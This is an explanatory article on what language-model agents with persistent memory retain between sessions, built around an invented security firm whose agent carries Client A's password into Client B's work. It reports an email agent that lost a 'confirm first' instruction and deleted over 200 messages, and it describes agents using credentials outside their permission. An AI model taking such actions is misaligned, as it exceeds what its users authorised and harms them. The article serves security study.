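# What language-model agents with persistent memory retain between sessions, and how retrieval brings it back

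## Sessions, memory stores and the question of carryover

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write text and also take actions, such as running a command or logging in to a website. Companies use agents for office work, programming and security testing, in which a client hires a tester to look for weaknesses in the client's own systems. Many agents now have persistent memory, meaning they write notes during one task and read them in later ones. This saves the agent from starting afresh each time, but an address or password it wrote down while working for one client can turn up while it works for another. How often that happens, and whether it has consequences, depends on the memory system, and these systems vary widely.

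### Why a model needs an outside store

A language model can draw on two sources: its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and its context window, which is the text it can read at one time. Ordinary use does not change the weights. The context window holds the current session, one continuous run of the agent, and the surrounding software discards that text when the session ends. The model then has no record of the session, which is why *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls language models "inherently stateless".

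The same is true from one message to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the developer has to send the whole conversation again with every request. The earlier replies in it need not have come from Claude at all; a developer can make them up. (Anthropic is trying out a feature that holds the conversation on its own servers, but a held conversation expires five minutes after the last request.)

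A memory store is a set of entries, kept in files or a database outside the model, that lets an agent carry information from one session to the next. At the start of a later session, or partway through, software copies some entries into the context window, where the model reads them as it reads any other text. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a design in which Claude asks to view, create or edit a file in a memory directory, and the developer's application carries out the request on storage that the developer controls. Anthropic also adds a standing instruction to the prompt for Claude to look in the directory before doing anything else, record progress along the way, and assume that the context window might be reset at any moment.

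An agent's notes can last longer than the session record they came from. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps its memory files until the user or Claude edits or deletes them.

### Writing, storing, retrieving, acting

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the working of such an agent into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

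$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t*, the agent receives an input *x*, such as a user's message or a tool's output. The function *R* selects entries from the memory *M* based on that input. The model, π, then chooses an action *a* based on the input, the selected entries and its current goals *g*. Finally, the function *U* updates the memory using the input, the action, the environment's feedback *o* and any reward signal *r*.

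The first equation shows that memory affects an action only through what *R* returns, so a stored password that never reaches the context window has no influence on the session. The second covers much more than adding a line to a file. Du points out that a well-designed *U* also summarises, merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes. The two equations form a loop in which the agent's actions determine what it writes and those notes shape its later actions, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps.

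Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, break the cycle into phases, four of which trace the path of a single detail. Writing commits it to memory, perhaps because a user asked for that, perhaps because the agent summarised a conversation or noted something it had observed. During storage the system indexes, compresses and merges entries, and evicts some of them. Retrieval selects entries and puts them in the context window, sometimes weeks after the write. In the last phase, which Lin and colleagues call execution, the retrieved entries begin to shape the agent's plans and its use of tools. (Their remaining two phases cover sharing between agents or users, and forgetting.)

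### Events, facts and procedures

Writers on agent memory borrow three terms from psychology. Episodic memory records particular events, semantic memory holds general facts, and procedural memory holds ways of doing things. In Du's example of the first two, a user corrects an agent's date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the agent keeps each correction as an episodic entry. It may later combine these into a semantic entry that the user prefers the day before the month, with no mention of the individual corrections. Du's example of procedural memory is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and saves each successful routine as a runnable program, with a plain-language description for finding it again.

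The terms classify entries only by their content, and Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning to Remember* against reading them as evidence that models remember the way people do. The terms are still useful here because one task can produce all three kinds of entry. Exact addresses and passwords probably appear mostly in the episodic entries. General facts tend to omit them, though a saved program may contain a particular machine's address.

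### Weights, long contexts and reference libraries

People use the word "memory" for several related things that behave differently. Model weights persist between sessions, and a developer can train new facts into them. But Du notes that facts in the weights are hard to locate, hard to remove and expensive to add, and that most deployed agents therefore rely on stores that people can inspect. For example, an administrator can open a notes file, find a client's password and delete it.

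A long context window lets a model read more within one session, but as Lin and colleagues point out, it does not create persistent memory, because nothing automatically keeps the window's contents for later. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a set of tests in which later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones, replacing an agent that managed its memory with one that had only a long context cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%.

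An agent may also search a fixed reference library while it works, which is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. The original version searched passages from Wikipedia. The search machinery is often the same as a memory store's, so the two are easy to confuse. Han and colleagues distinguish them by life cycle, since a memory system has to decide what to store, when to update it and when to delete it. A memory store collects what the agent comes across in its own work, which could include a client's password, while a library of product manuals would contain one only if somebody put it there.

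### Client A and Client B

In this invented example, a security firm runs one agent, with one memory store, for all its clients. In March the agent finishes an authorised engagement (one bounded piece of work against a named set of systems) for Client A. Its notes name a backup server at 192.0.2.15 and give the password of the service account (an account used by software) that runs the nightly backups. The password is a credential, as is any key or token that gives access to a system. In April the firm asks the agent to test a backup server at 198.51.100.20 for Client B. The scope of that engagement, meaning the systems, accounts and actions it permits, covers only Client B's machines. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, reserves both addresses for examples in *RFC 5737*, so neither belongs to a real organisation.

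The two jobs resemble each other, and a search of the store for notes about backup servers could well bring up Client A's. If details recorded in one engagement appear in another, that is carryover. It is worth keeping apart from the mere fact of storage, and from what the agent does next:

| Event | In the example | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Client A's password stays in the firm's store after March | The firm holds a secret for longer than Client A may expect |
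| Exposure | The password reaches the context window during Client B's test | It can spread into Client B's logs or report, even if the agent never tries it |
| Use | The agent tries to log in with it | Client B's server receives Client A's password, or the agent enters Client A's server after its permission has ended |

Some old details should reappear in later sessions. If the work for Client A had taken a week, with a new session each day, the agent should know on Tuesday about the password and the server it found on Monday. Du describes a debugging assistant without memory that rediscovers the layout of the same code every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The purpose of memory is to avoid this repetition, and Anthropic advises developers to have each session read a progress log at the start and update it at the end.

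*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes relevant entries from admissible ones. An entry is relevant if it can help answer the request, and admissible if the agent may use it for that request. Client A's password is relevant both on the Tuesday and in April, but admissible only on the Tuesday. To be admissible, an entry must belong to the right person or project, policy must permit its use, and it must not be out of date for the question. Each test can come out yes, no or unresolved, and a single no rules the entry out.

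Nobody can therefore settle the matter by reading the entry alone. A person or program has to know where the entry came from, for whom, when and under what permission. Wang and colleagues tested two automatic checkers that were given only text. On 72 test cases, neither caught any violations when limited to wrongly rejecting at most 1% of the needed entries.

*Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, suggests distinguishing information kept to resume an unfinished job from information kept to influence future work. The two usually need different rules on retention and access. Client A's password is needed to resume a job, while a general method for checking backups that names no client is something the firm would want to reuse with other clients. Keeping both in the same store under the same rules causes problems.

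### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about carryover runs as follows:

1. The agent writes details of a task to a store that outlasts the task.
2. Those details survive later rewriting of the store.
3. Retrieval ranks entries by their resemblance to the new task and ignores whether the new task has permission to see them.
4. The agent acts on what retrieval puts in front of it.

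If all four hold, Client A's password ends up in a login attempt during Client B's test. But each can fail while the others stand. In terms of probability, the chance of use is a product:

$$P(\text{use}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{survives} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{exposed} \mid \text{survives}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{exposed})$$

If each of the four steps happened in half the cases where it could, the agent would use the old credential in one case out of sixteen. If any one step almost never happened, use would be just as rare or rarer. The formula assumes that the agent can get the old credential only through its memory. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in a shorter version of the formula that begins at exposure. The assumption held in their simulated apps, where no agent acted in another person's account in 500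 runs without memory. They also point out that measuring only exposure and treating it as harm amounts to assuming that exposure always leads to use.

Anthropic reports that Claude "usually refuses" to write sensitive information to its memory files, and advises developers who want a stronger guarantee to strip such data out before saving. AAIF likewise counts secrets, private keys and raw tool output among the weaker candidates for long-term storage. The instruction to record progress can conflict with this advice, because for a security tester a newly found password is progress. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, a 2026 paper, describes a similar conflict in a hypothetical laboratory. An agent saves one researcher's crystallography methods in a shared playbook because they improve its work, then summarises them for a colleague who asks what the group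 is doing. The disclosure happens without any attack, because the agent has no means of telling what is safe to share.

Repeated summarizing can destroy details that an agent has saved. Du describes an agent that has 50 interactions a day and repeatedly condenses its own history. After a week, its 350 exchanges have gone through at least three rounds of summary, and a rare but important instruction, such as never to call the production database directly, tends to disappear by the third. A password that appears once in a long log could be lost the same way. But a note restricting the password's use, such as "Client A only", is just as easy to lose, and if the summary keeps the password but drops the note, the store is more dangerous than it was before.

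Systems differ in whether retrieval checks permissions. *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a shared memory that removes entries the requesting agent may not read before ranking the rest, so a close match cannot override a missing permission. Claude Code partitions memory by default, giving each project its own directory to keep its entries out of other projects' sessions. Partitions fail when software doesn't apply them. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that AgentMemory did not keep different users' entries apart, and that a later bug report identified a missing filter in its shared search.

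Some systems don't rank memories. According to *PersistBench* (2026), the most widely deployed assistants with memory put every stored memory into the context window. For these systems, the third premise is false as worded, but anything in the store is certain to be exposed. Client A's entries get through because there is no permission check; ranking only determines which of them come first.

The best evidence so far on whether agents act on what they retrieve comes from So and colleagues, who built a shared store of 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users of shopping, mail, payment and other apps. With five notes retrieved per task, the notes included another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. A DeepSeek model nevertheless used such a credential in none of 60 runs when the notes read as accounts of earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they read as facts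 about the current user. In a stress test, the researchers replaced the user's own credential with someone else's and left off the owner's name, and each of seven models then used it in at least 28 of 35 runs. The low figures may not transfer to security testing, which the study did not cover, because trying credentials can be part of a tester's job, while an office assistant has little reason to try a stranger's password.

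## Memory kept close to the original: logs, vector stores and files

The first premise is that the agent writes task details to a lasting store. This is almost certain to hold when software records everything the agent does. When the model chooses what to write down, whether it holds depends on the model's judgement and on any filter that runs before saving.

To compare the designs, suppose the agent printed the backup software's sixty-line configuration file and found Client A's password on one of the lines. It then logged in with the password, confirmed that the account could read the backups, and wrote up the finding.

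### Full logs

An episodic log records a session's user messages, model replies, tool calls and tool results in order. The software around the model adds each one as it happens, without the model or the user having to decide what is worth keeping, so P(written) in the formula for the four premises is nearly 1. All sixty lines of the configuration file go into the log, including the password unless something removes it.

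Claude Code keeps a log like this for every session, as a text file on the user's machine. Anthropic's *claude directory*, a guide to the files the program creates, warns that if a command prints a credential, the credential ends up in the log. The logs are not encrypted, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found that he had accumulated 379 MB of them.

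By default, Claude Code deletes a transcript after 30 days. If the work for Client A ended on March 20, the password would stay on disk until about April 19, well into the work for Client B. Users can shorten the period to one day, lengthen it, or turn transcripts off. Willison published a setting that delays deletion for 274 years. Sessions run in Anthropic's desktop app have no age limit unless someone sets one.

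A new Claude Code session does not load old transcripts, so a transcript on disk does not by itself affect later work. Hermes, an open-source agent from the company Nous Research, uses its logs as memory by saving every session in a database and giving the model a tool to search it. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, a search can reach conversations from weeks before and returns the original messages without summary or truncation. The search index described in the company's *session storage* covers tool names and tool calls as well as message text. In April, a search for "backup server" could therefore bring back the configuration file line for line.

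Hermes has a command for deleting old sessions, but the user has to run it. On chat platforms such as Telegram and Discord, Hermes treats a chat as one continuous session that survives restarts and can run for weeks. A firm that directs its agent through a single chat, and never tells it to start a new session, would have Client A's and Client B's work in the same session.

### Vector stores

Logs soon outgrow the context window, so many systems cut them into passages and retrieve a few at a time. A vector store finds passages by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. Du describes current agents' stores as filled with tool-call logs, observations, user corrections and partial plans.

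OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, has a fairly typical procedure for filling its store. In outline, OpenClaw's *Builtin memory engine* gives these steps:

1. The software watches the agent's memory files and starts work about a second and a half after one of them changes.
2. It cuts the text into passages of 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), each of which repeats the last 80 tokens of the passage before.
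3. It sends each passage to an embedding model, which returns the list of numbers.
4. It saves the numbers, the text of the passage and a record of the passage's origin in a database.

With these settings each passage starts 320 tokens after the previous one, so a text of *N* tokens produces

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{N - 80}{320} \right\rceil$$

passages, or 31 for a text of 10,000 tokens. A quarter of the text falls in an overlap, which gives a short password about one chance in four of being in two passages.

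Embedding a passage does not anonymise it, because the database also keeps the original text for the model to read. The embedding is used only to find the passage, so a password that a tool printed comes back unchanged. Embedding can also send the password off the user's machine, as happens in OpenClaw, which uses OpenAI's embedding model by default. Users can avoid this by running an embedding model locally.

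However, cutting a text into passages can separate Client A's password from the client's name. If a long log names the client only at the top, the passage with the password may include an address and an account name but nothing to show whose they are. This is a harmful example of cutting too finely. Du warns that very fine cuts break multi-step reasoning into "meaningless shards", while very coarse ones bury the useful part in noise.

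A database can make up for this by recording each passage's origin in a separate field. OpenClaw records whether a passage came from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system, along with the session type and the time, but none of these labels identifies a client. Notes from work inside a code repository should also include the repository's name, which helps identify the client only if each client has a separate repository.

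OpenClaw indexes memory files by default and session transcripts only if the user turns that on. When it indexes transcripts, it includes ordinary messages and replies but leaves out automatic notices about finished commands, along with any output they quote. The password would therefore be more likely to enter the index through the agent's write-up than through the printed file. It would then stay in the index as long as the source text remained. When someone edits a memory file, OpenClaw embeds the new text and drops the passages it replaced. Clearing the index alone achieves little, because OpenClaw can rebuild it from the same files.

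### Stores of successful tasks

Some agents save a task only if it worked. Srivastava and He describe this design in *MemoryGraft* (2025), a study of attacks on agent memory. The agent receives a request *q* and produces a trace *R<sub>q</sub>* of its reasoning and actions. If the task counts as a success, the software adds the pair to the memory *M*:

$$M \leftarrow M \cup \{(q, R_q)\}$$

Some agents save records of successful tasks and, in later sessions, put those from similar tasks into the prompt as worked examples. Srivastava and He give the example of DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent in MetaGPT, which is a framework for building software with teams of agents. DataInterpreter keeps its memory in a shared folder, so every later run can draw on earlier successes, and each entry stays until somebody purges the store.

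For Client A, *q* would be the request to test the backup server, and *R<sub>q</sub>* would be the steps the agent took, including the login. The test for success would not keep the login out of the store, and may make matters worse. It would discard runs in which no password worked and save successful runs along with the password that opened the server, so over many tasks the store would tend to fill with working credentials. The design in *MemoryGraft* also doesn't record where an entry came from, so nothing attached to the pair would show that the login belonged to Client A when a later session retrieved it.

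This is an inference from the design. Srivastava and He used data-analysis tasks and did not look for credentials. Their formula is a simplified model of how frameworks like MetaGPT behave, and DataInterpreter may store less than the full trace.

### Memory files

Claude Code, Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), OpenClaw and Hermes all keep notes in plain-text files that a person can open and edit. The password ends up in these files only if it is judged worth saving.

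*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes files that the software loads at the start of every session from files that the agent reads only if it decides to. A password in an automatically loaded file enters the context window whatever the task, without a search. Because these files take up space in every session, the makers keep them short. The triggers and limits in the table below come from the four products' guides: Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, OpenAI's *Memories*, OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, and *Persistent Memory*. The last column is a guess at what each would hold.

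| Agent | What triggers a note | What loads at the start of a session | Likely trace of the Client A task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude judges that the information would help later, or the user asks | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file | A line in the index and a short file on the backup server |
| Codex | A past session has been idle for long enough | A summary of earlier sessions | The server and the method, with the password blanked out |
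| OpenClaw | The agent notes things as it works, with a reminder before a long conversation is condensed | Long-term notes and a user profile, up to a size limit | A detailed entry in the daily note, possibly with the password |
| Hermes | The agent learns a lasting fact or finishes a piece of work | Up to 2,200 characters of notes and 1,375 of user profile | One dense line with the address and how to log in |

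Claude Code saves four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections, decisions and deadlines in current work, and where to find outside information. It skips anything it can work out from the code. A password fits none of the four kinds well, though a server's address might go under outside information. A bigger risk is that Claude Code treats a whole repository as one project, so a security firm that keeps its testing scripts for every client in one repository would have one memory for all its clients.

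Hermes saves facts about servers and finished work without waiting for a request. Nous Research advises against saving log files and other large blocks of data, which would rule out the sixty-line configuration file but still allow one useful line from it. One of the company's examples of a good entry gives a staging server's internal address, the login port and the location of the key. The entry doesn't contain the key itself, but an agent running on the same machine could presumably open the key file. Hermes also scans new entries for signs of an attack, such as instructions to send credentials elsewhere, but the scan may not catch a password stated plainly.

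An agent's claim that it saved something is weak evidence that it did. Nous Research reports that models with fewer than roughly 30 billion parameters often say they have saved something without having called the memory tool. The company tells users to check the file itself.

Codex has the most direct protection against storing the password. Its memory feature is off by default, and OpenAI redacts secrets from the notes that a model generates in the background from past sessions. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Memory Internals* that the filter looks for common patterns such as keys, tokens, passwords and connection strings before anything reaches the memory files. It probably catches a key with a standard format more reliably than a password that looks like an ordinary phrase, and it isn't designed to remove a server's address. The session records used to make the notes may still contain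 the secret. OpenAI tells users not to store secrets in memories and to review the files before sharing them.

OpenClaw keeps the most detailed notes of the four. Its daily files hold observations and session summaries, and before the software condenses a long conversation, it runs a hidden turn that reminds the agent to save anything important. For a tester in the middle of a job, that could well include a working login. The company's guides differ on when daily notes load. *Memory overview* says that today's and yesterday's notes load when the user starts a new session with certain commands, while *Memory architecture* lists daily notes as available only through recall. In both versions, the agent has to search for any notes older than yesterday's.

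OpenClaw also advises that notes affecting later actions should record who owns the information, when it expires and what the agent should avoid doing. A note on Client A's password could include "for Client A's systems only, until March 31". But OpenClaw cautions that memory does not enforce policy, so the restriction works only if the model reads it and complies.

### Settings, histories and approved commands

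Other files near the memory files also outlast a session and can contain the same password. Besides transcripts and memory, Claude Code's folder holds settings, a history of the user's prompts and the login for the user's account. When a user tells Claude Code to stop asking about a command, the program adds the command, including any password in it, to a list of approved commands in a settings file.

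Software from Dreadnode, a company that makes agents for security testing, likewise keeps transcripts, reports, login tokens and the last 500 prompts in one folder. Dreadnode's *Local storage* notes that a backup of the folder includes every local session.

All of these files count as storage, so Client A has reason to care about them. They matter less for exposure, because the software normally reads them for its own purposes and does not place them in the context window as memories. For example, it checks the list of approved commands to decide whether to ask the user's permission. This may not hold for an agent that can open files freely. If it searches the disk for the word "backup", it could find the password in an old transcript as easily as in a memory file.

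### Deleting a detail

By April, Client A's password could be in a transcript, a daily note, a database passage and a backup. AAIF points out that deleting a conversation does not delete information from it that was saved in summaries, caches and shared memories. Deleting a line from a memory file also does not change the transcript.

Claude Code has a purge command that deletes a project's transcripts, memory and lines in the prompt history. The command does not delete the session's folder of temporary files, where Claude may have saved intermediate results. It also does not delete any snapshot of the program's working memory that a user made while debugging, which contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held.

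OpenClaw can remove the entries that came from a chosen session, and it keeps a record of the session so that later indexing does not restore them. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* lists what this can miss: the original transcript, notes that the agent wrote directly into a file, paraphrases, outside backups and the stores of other agents. If the agent wrote about a password in its daily note in its own words, for example, the command might not find it. Deleting entries from the database also does not guarantee that the data has left the disk. OpenClaw acknowledges this and cites *Ghost Vectors*, a study of recovering entries from vector stores that had only marked them as deleted.

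Codex has a command that wipes all its memories at once. Vaughan (2026), in *Memory Lifecycle Management*, links it to users' common complaint that memories from one project turned up in another. He recommends the command for people who switch between unrelated projects, but a firm that used it between clients would also lose the general methods it wanted to keep.

Copying memories from one product to another can mix notes that the first product kept separate. OpenClaw can copy notes from Codex, Claude Code and Hermes. It takes the memory files of every Claude Code project and adds them to one searchable index. If a firm had used separate repositories, and so separate memories, for Client A and Client B, the import would put both clients' notes in the same index.

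## Memory the model rewrites: reflections, self-edited tiers and skill libraries

When a model condenses its notes, the survival of a stored password depends mostly on whether the summary replaces the original notes or is stored alongside them. Several of the best-known designs keep the originals, so the probability that a password survives once written, P(survives | written), stays close to 1 however vague the summary is.

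When a model rewrites a note, it can also keep a password but drop the restriction on its use. In the examples below, the agent's note from March reads, "Client A only, until March 31: the nightly backup account on 192.0.2.15 accepts PASSWORD", where PASSWORD stands for the real password.

### Reflections

A reflection is a general statement that a model writes from several earlier entries and stores as a new one. The idea comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with characters run by ChatGPT. Each character has a memory stream, which is a time-stamped list of everything it observes. The model rates each observation's importance from 1 to 10 as it comes in. (Tidying a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8.) Reflection then takes five steps:

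1. The software adds up the ratings of recent events and starts a reflection when the total passes 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day.
2. The model reads the 100 latest records and proposes three broad questions they could answer, such as what a character named Klaus is passionate about.
3. The software searches the stream with each question and collects the matching records, including earlier reflections.
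4. The model writes five insights and cites the records that support each one.
5. The software adds the insights to the stream, with pointers to the cited records.

One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. This is more general than the observation that he is reading a book on the subject, but it still contains his name and his topic. The observations also stay in the stream, where later searches, which score entries by recency, importance and relevance, can find them. A reflection on Client A's backup server would therefore leave the entry with the password in place and add another that points back to it. The pointer does help a person checking the reflection trace where it came from.

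In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) used reflections to help an agent retry a task it had failed. One model, the actor, attempts the task. An evaluator, which can be another model or a simple rule, scores the attempt. If it failed, a further model reads the record and writes a short account of what went wrong, which the actor reads before trying again. The software keeps only the last one to three accounts. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game.

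In one task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It failed, then wrote in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp first and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1 and succeeded. The exact location probably helped at least as much as the general lesson, because the room was the same both times. In another room, desk 1 might have no lamp. Similarly, an agent retrying a failed test of Client A's server would have reason to write down the server's address, but that address wouldn't help in a test for Client B.

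*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reflections as general lessons that don't depend on context, such as a programming agent learning to check for empty lists. Some reflections are that general, but the desk lamp example shows that the method doesn't guarantee it. Developers still use the design. The agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) stores at most three reflections and drops the oldest to make room, so three more failures would push out anything the agent had written about Client A.

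### Memory that the model edits

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) credits *Generative Agents* with the principle that an agent manages its own memory, and traces the memory files of today's coding agents back to it. In *MemGPT*, Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) extended the principle with a self-editing memory, in which the model itself decides what to save, change and move. They borrowed the method from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk so that programs can run as if the computer had more memory than it does.

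MemGPT divides the context window into fixed instructions, a small working context for key facts (later systems often call it core memory) and a queue of recent messages. Outside the window are two databases. Recall storage holds every message, and archival storage holds whatever text the model chooses to put there. The model moves text by writing function calls, which are structured requests that the software carries out. As a conversation grows, this happens:

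1. The software copies each message and reply to recall storage as it arrives.
2. When the window is about 70% full, the software warns the model that old messages will soon leave the window. The model can then save important facts to the working context or to archival storage.
3. When the window is full, the software removes a batch of messages and generates a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages.
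4. The summary goes to the front of the queue. The removed messages stay in recall storage indefinitely, and the model can search for them.

After the warning in step 2, a security agent might well copy Client A's login to the working context. The password would then be visible to the model during every later task until the model removed it, as it would be in an automatically loaded memory file. If the agent did not copy the login, the summary might omit it, but recall storage would still contain it.

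*MemGPT* reports an experiment in which models answered narrow questions about what people had said in five earlier chat sessions. With only a summary of those sessions, GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly. With MemGPT, which let it search the full messages, it answered 92.5% correctly. The chats were casual, and a model summarising a security test might be more likely to keep a password. Still, the result suggests that summaries drop many details and that searching the original messages recovers most of them.

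More recent designs add more tiers or give the model more control. *ThinkFlow* (2026) describes MemoryOS as having short-term, mid-term and long-term storage and grouping conversations by topic. This grouping could put two clients' backup tests together. In *MemReader* (2026), small models decide whether to write a piece of information, hold it until more arrives or filter it out. *MemOS* (2025) includes a component for access control.

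*Uni-Mem* (2026) trains a model to manage memory with four tools that search, create, update and delete records. The create tool's instructions are to preserve names, dates and quantities and to give each new fact its own record. Preserving dates would help keep "until March 31", but if the model treats the password and its time limit as two facts, it will store them separately, and a search could return one without the other. The update tool replaces a record's text and embedding, so an update that leaves out the password removes it from the record.

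### Extracted facts and linked notes

*Mem0* (2025) presents a memory system, also called Mem0, that developers can add to an agent. It stores short facts instead of whole messages. A model first reads new messages along with some history and lists candidate facts. The software then finds stored facts similar to each candidate, and the model decides whether to add the candidate, change or delete an existing fact, or do nothing. *MemFactory* (2026), a framework for training memory systems, offers the same four operations and reserves deletion for obsolete or contradicted facts.

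This works well for a changed password, since the new one contradicts the old. The end of an engagement is harder to catch. Client A's password may still be correct in April, and nothing contradicts the entry unless the agent receives a message that its permission has ended. The model could also make the opposite error and mistake the address of Client B's backup server for a correction of Client A's.

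A consolidation prompt in *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory in assistants, tells the model to keep any conditions and exceptions that are still valid. That instruction would help preserve the condition "Client A only". But the prompt also tells the model to delete as little as possible, which would make it more likely to keep the password too.

*A-MEM* (2025) follows the Zettelkasten method, in which a scholar keeps notes on cards that refer to one another. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that A-MEM's released code calls a model twice for each new item. In the first call, the model writes keywords, tags and a description of the context. In the second, it reads the new note along with its nearest neighbours, decides which links to strengthen, and can rewrite the neighbours' tags and context. Later searches compare embeddings and follow the links without calling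 a model.

With this design, work for Client B can change the notes from Client A. The model might link the April note on a backup server to the March one, so a search that found the April note would also return the March note. It might also change the March note's context from "Client A backup test" to "backup server tests", which would no longer identify the password as Client A's. Both are inferences from how the code works, and only experiments could show how often either happens.

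### Skill libraries

A skill library stores procedures or programs for later tasks. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent that builds its library by trial and error. GPT-4 writes a program for a task, such as making a stone shovel, and the software runs it and returns any errors and feedback from the game. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. The agent gets four rounds to fix the program before it moves on to another task. If the program works, the software stores it in the library, indexed by an embedding of its description. For each new task, the software retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match most closely.

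The prompt asks GPT-4 to write "generic and reusable" code. To test whether the skills transferred, the researchers emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four new tasks. With its library, the agent completed every task in all three runs, in 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed one run. The test favored general code, because a program tied to the location of one tree would have been useless in the new world. Security work may not favor general code. As with the stores of successful tasks, a check for success on Client A's server would pass a program with the address and password written into it.

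*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a web agent whose memory deliberately leaves out specific values. When a model classifies a task as successful, another prompt extracts routines from it and replaces the task's details with variables, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". One routine, login(username, password), types in whatever values the agent supplies. If the model followed this prompt on the work for Client A, the store would keep the login method but not the password.

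In the experiments, abstracting action sequences into routines improved performance modestly at best. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier autonomous agent. But a version that stored whole action sequences without abstracting them scored 35.6%. On Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, abstraction raised the share of correct steps from 43.4% to 45.1% and the share of completed tasks from 2.0% to 4.8%. These scores don't measure how often a routine kept a specific value where it should have had a variable.

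Memp (2025) condenses the record of a task into step-by-step procedures and revises them as evidence accumulates. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) places these procedures between full records and the abstract routines of *Agent Workflow Memory* in level of detail, so a procedure might or might not include an address. *Auto-Dreamer* also describes ReasoningBank as storing an agent's reasoning and main decisions, which could easily include the login details after a successful login.

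A workflow can also retain the original values even when its steps use variables. *ALLOY* (2025) turns a user's demonstration into a reusable workflow. Its prompt includes instructions to replace web addresses, user names and exact IDs with placeholders, and to store one to three example values for each placeholder at the end of the workflow. A workflow from the Client A task could therefore have placeholders in its steps but the real address and password at the end, and a person who reviewed only the steps would approve it.

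### Rewriting the Client A note

The table gives some forms that the March note could take. All the wordings are invented.

| Form | Possible entry | Host and password | "Client A only, until March 31" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reflection | "I should have tried the backup account first. It opens 192.0.2.15 with PASSWORD." | Kept | Lost |
| General reflection | "Check early whether backup software stores passwords in plain text." | Removed | Not needed |
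| Core-memory fact | "Backup server: 192.0.2.15, password PASSWORD." | Kept | Lost |
| Core-memory fact with conditions | "Client A only, until March 31: 192.0.2.15, password PASSWORD." | Kept | Kept |
| Skill with fixed values | check_backups("192.0.2.15", "PASSWORD") | Kept | Lost |
| Skill with variables | check_backups(host, password) | Replaced by variables | Not needed |

The general reflection and the skill with variables are the versions the firm would want to reuse for Client B. They are safe only if the agent can't retrieve another copy of the note. To run check_backups for Client B, the agent needs a host and a password. It should take them from the new engagement's instructions, but if these are incomplete, it may search its memory and find both in the original March note.

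### Facts that outlive their conditions

In February 2026, an email agent's software condensed its conversation and dropped the owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, cite this as an example of memory creating a permission nobody gave. Their study and two others from 2026 measure this kind of loss. All three are relevant to whether a note like "Client A only" would last, though none tested whether one client's credentials turn up in another's work.

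Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, compared Mem0 and LangMem, a similar product from LangChain, with a store that keeps messages word for word. In Kwon's invented scenario, an agent grants or denies requests according to a person's clearance. A user mentions in passing that Alice is now an administrator, though her real clearance is the lowest. In all ten runs, both products turned the remark into a plain record that omitted the speaker, while the word-for-word store kept the speaker every time.

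Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but most of the test sentences state the promotion outright. They are therefore better evidence that the products drop who made a claim than that the products drop the speaker's doubt. A smaller test of one product, Zep, did use hedged wording. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a plain fact in 11 of 12 attempts, but never did this with "probably an admin" in 12 attempts.

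Another of Kwon's tests is closer to the case of Client A. Alice really was an administrator early in the session and later lost the role. When the session mentioned the change, both products updated their records, and the agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the session, both products kept the old role, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of the 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 with LangMem. A client's permission can easily end this way, when a report is signed and nobody tells the agent. Kwon wrote all the scenarios, so the results show how the error arises but not how common it is.

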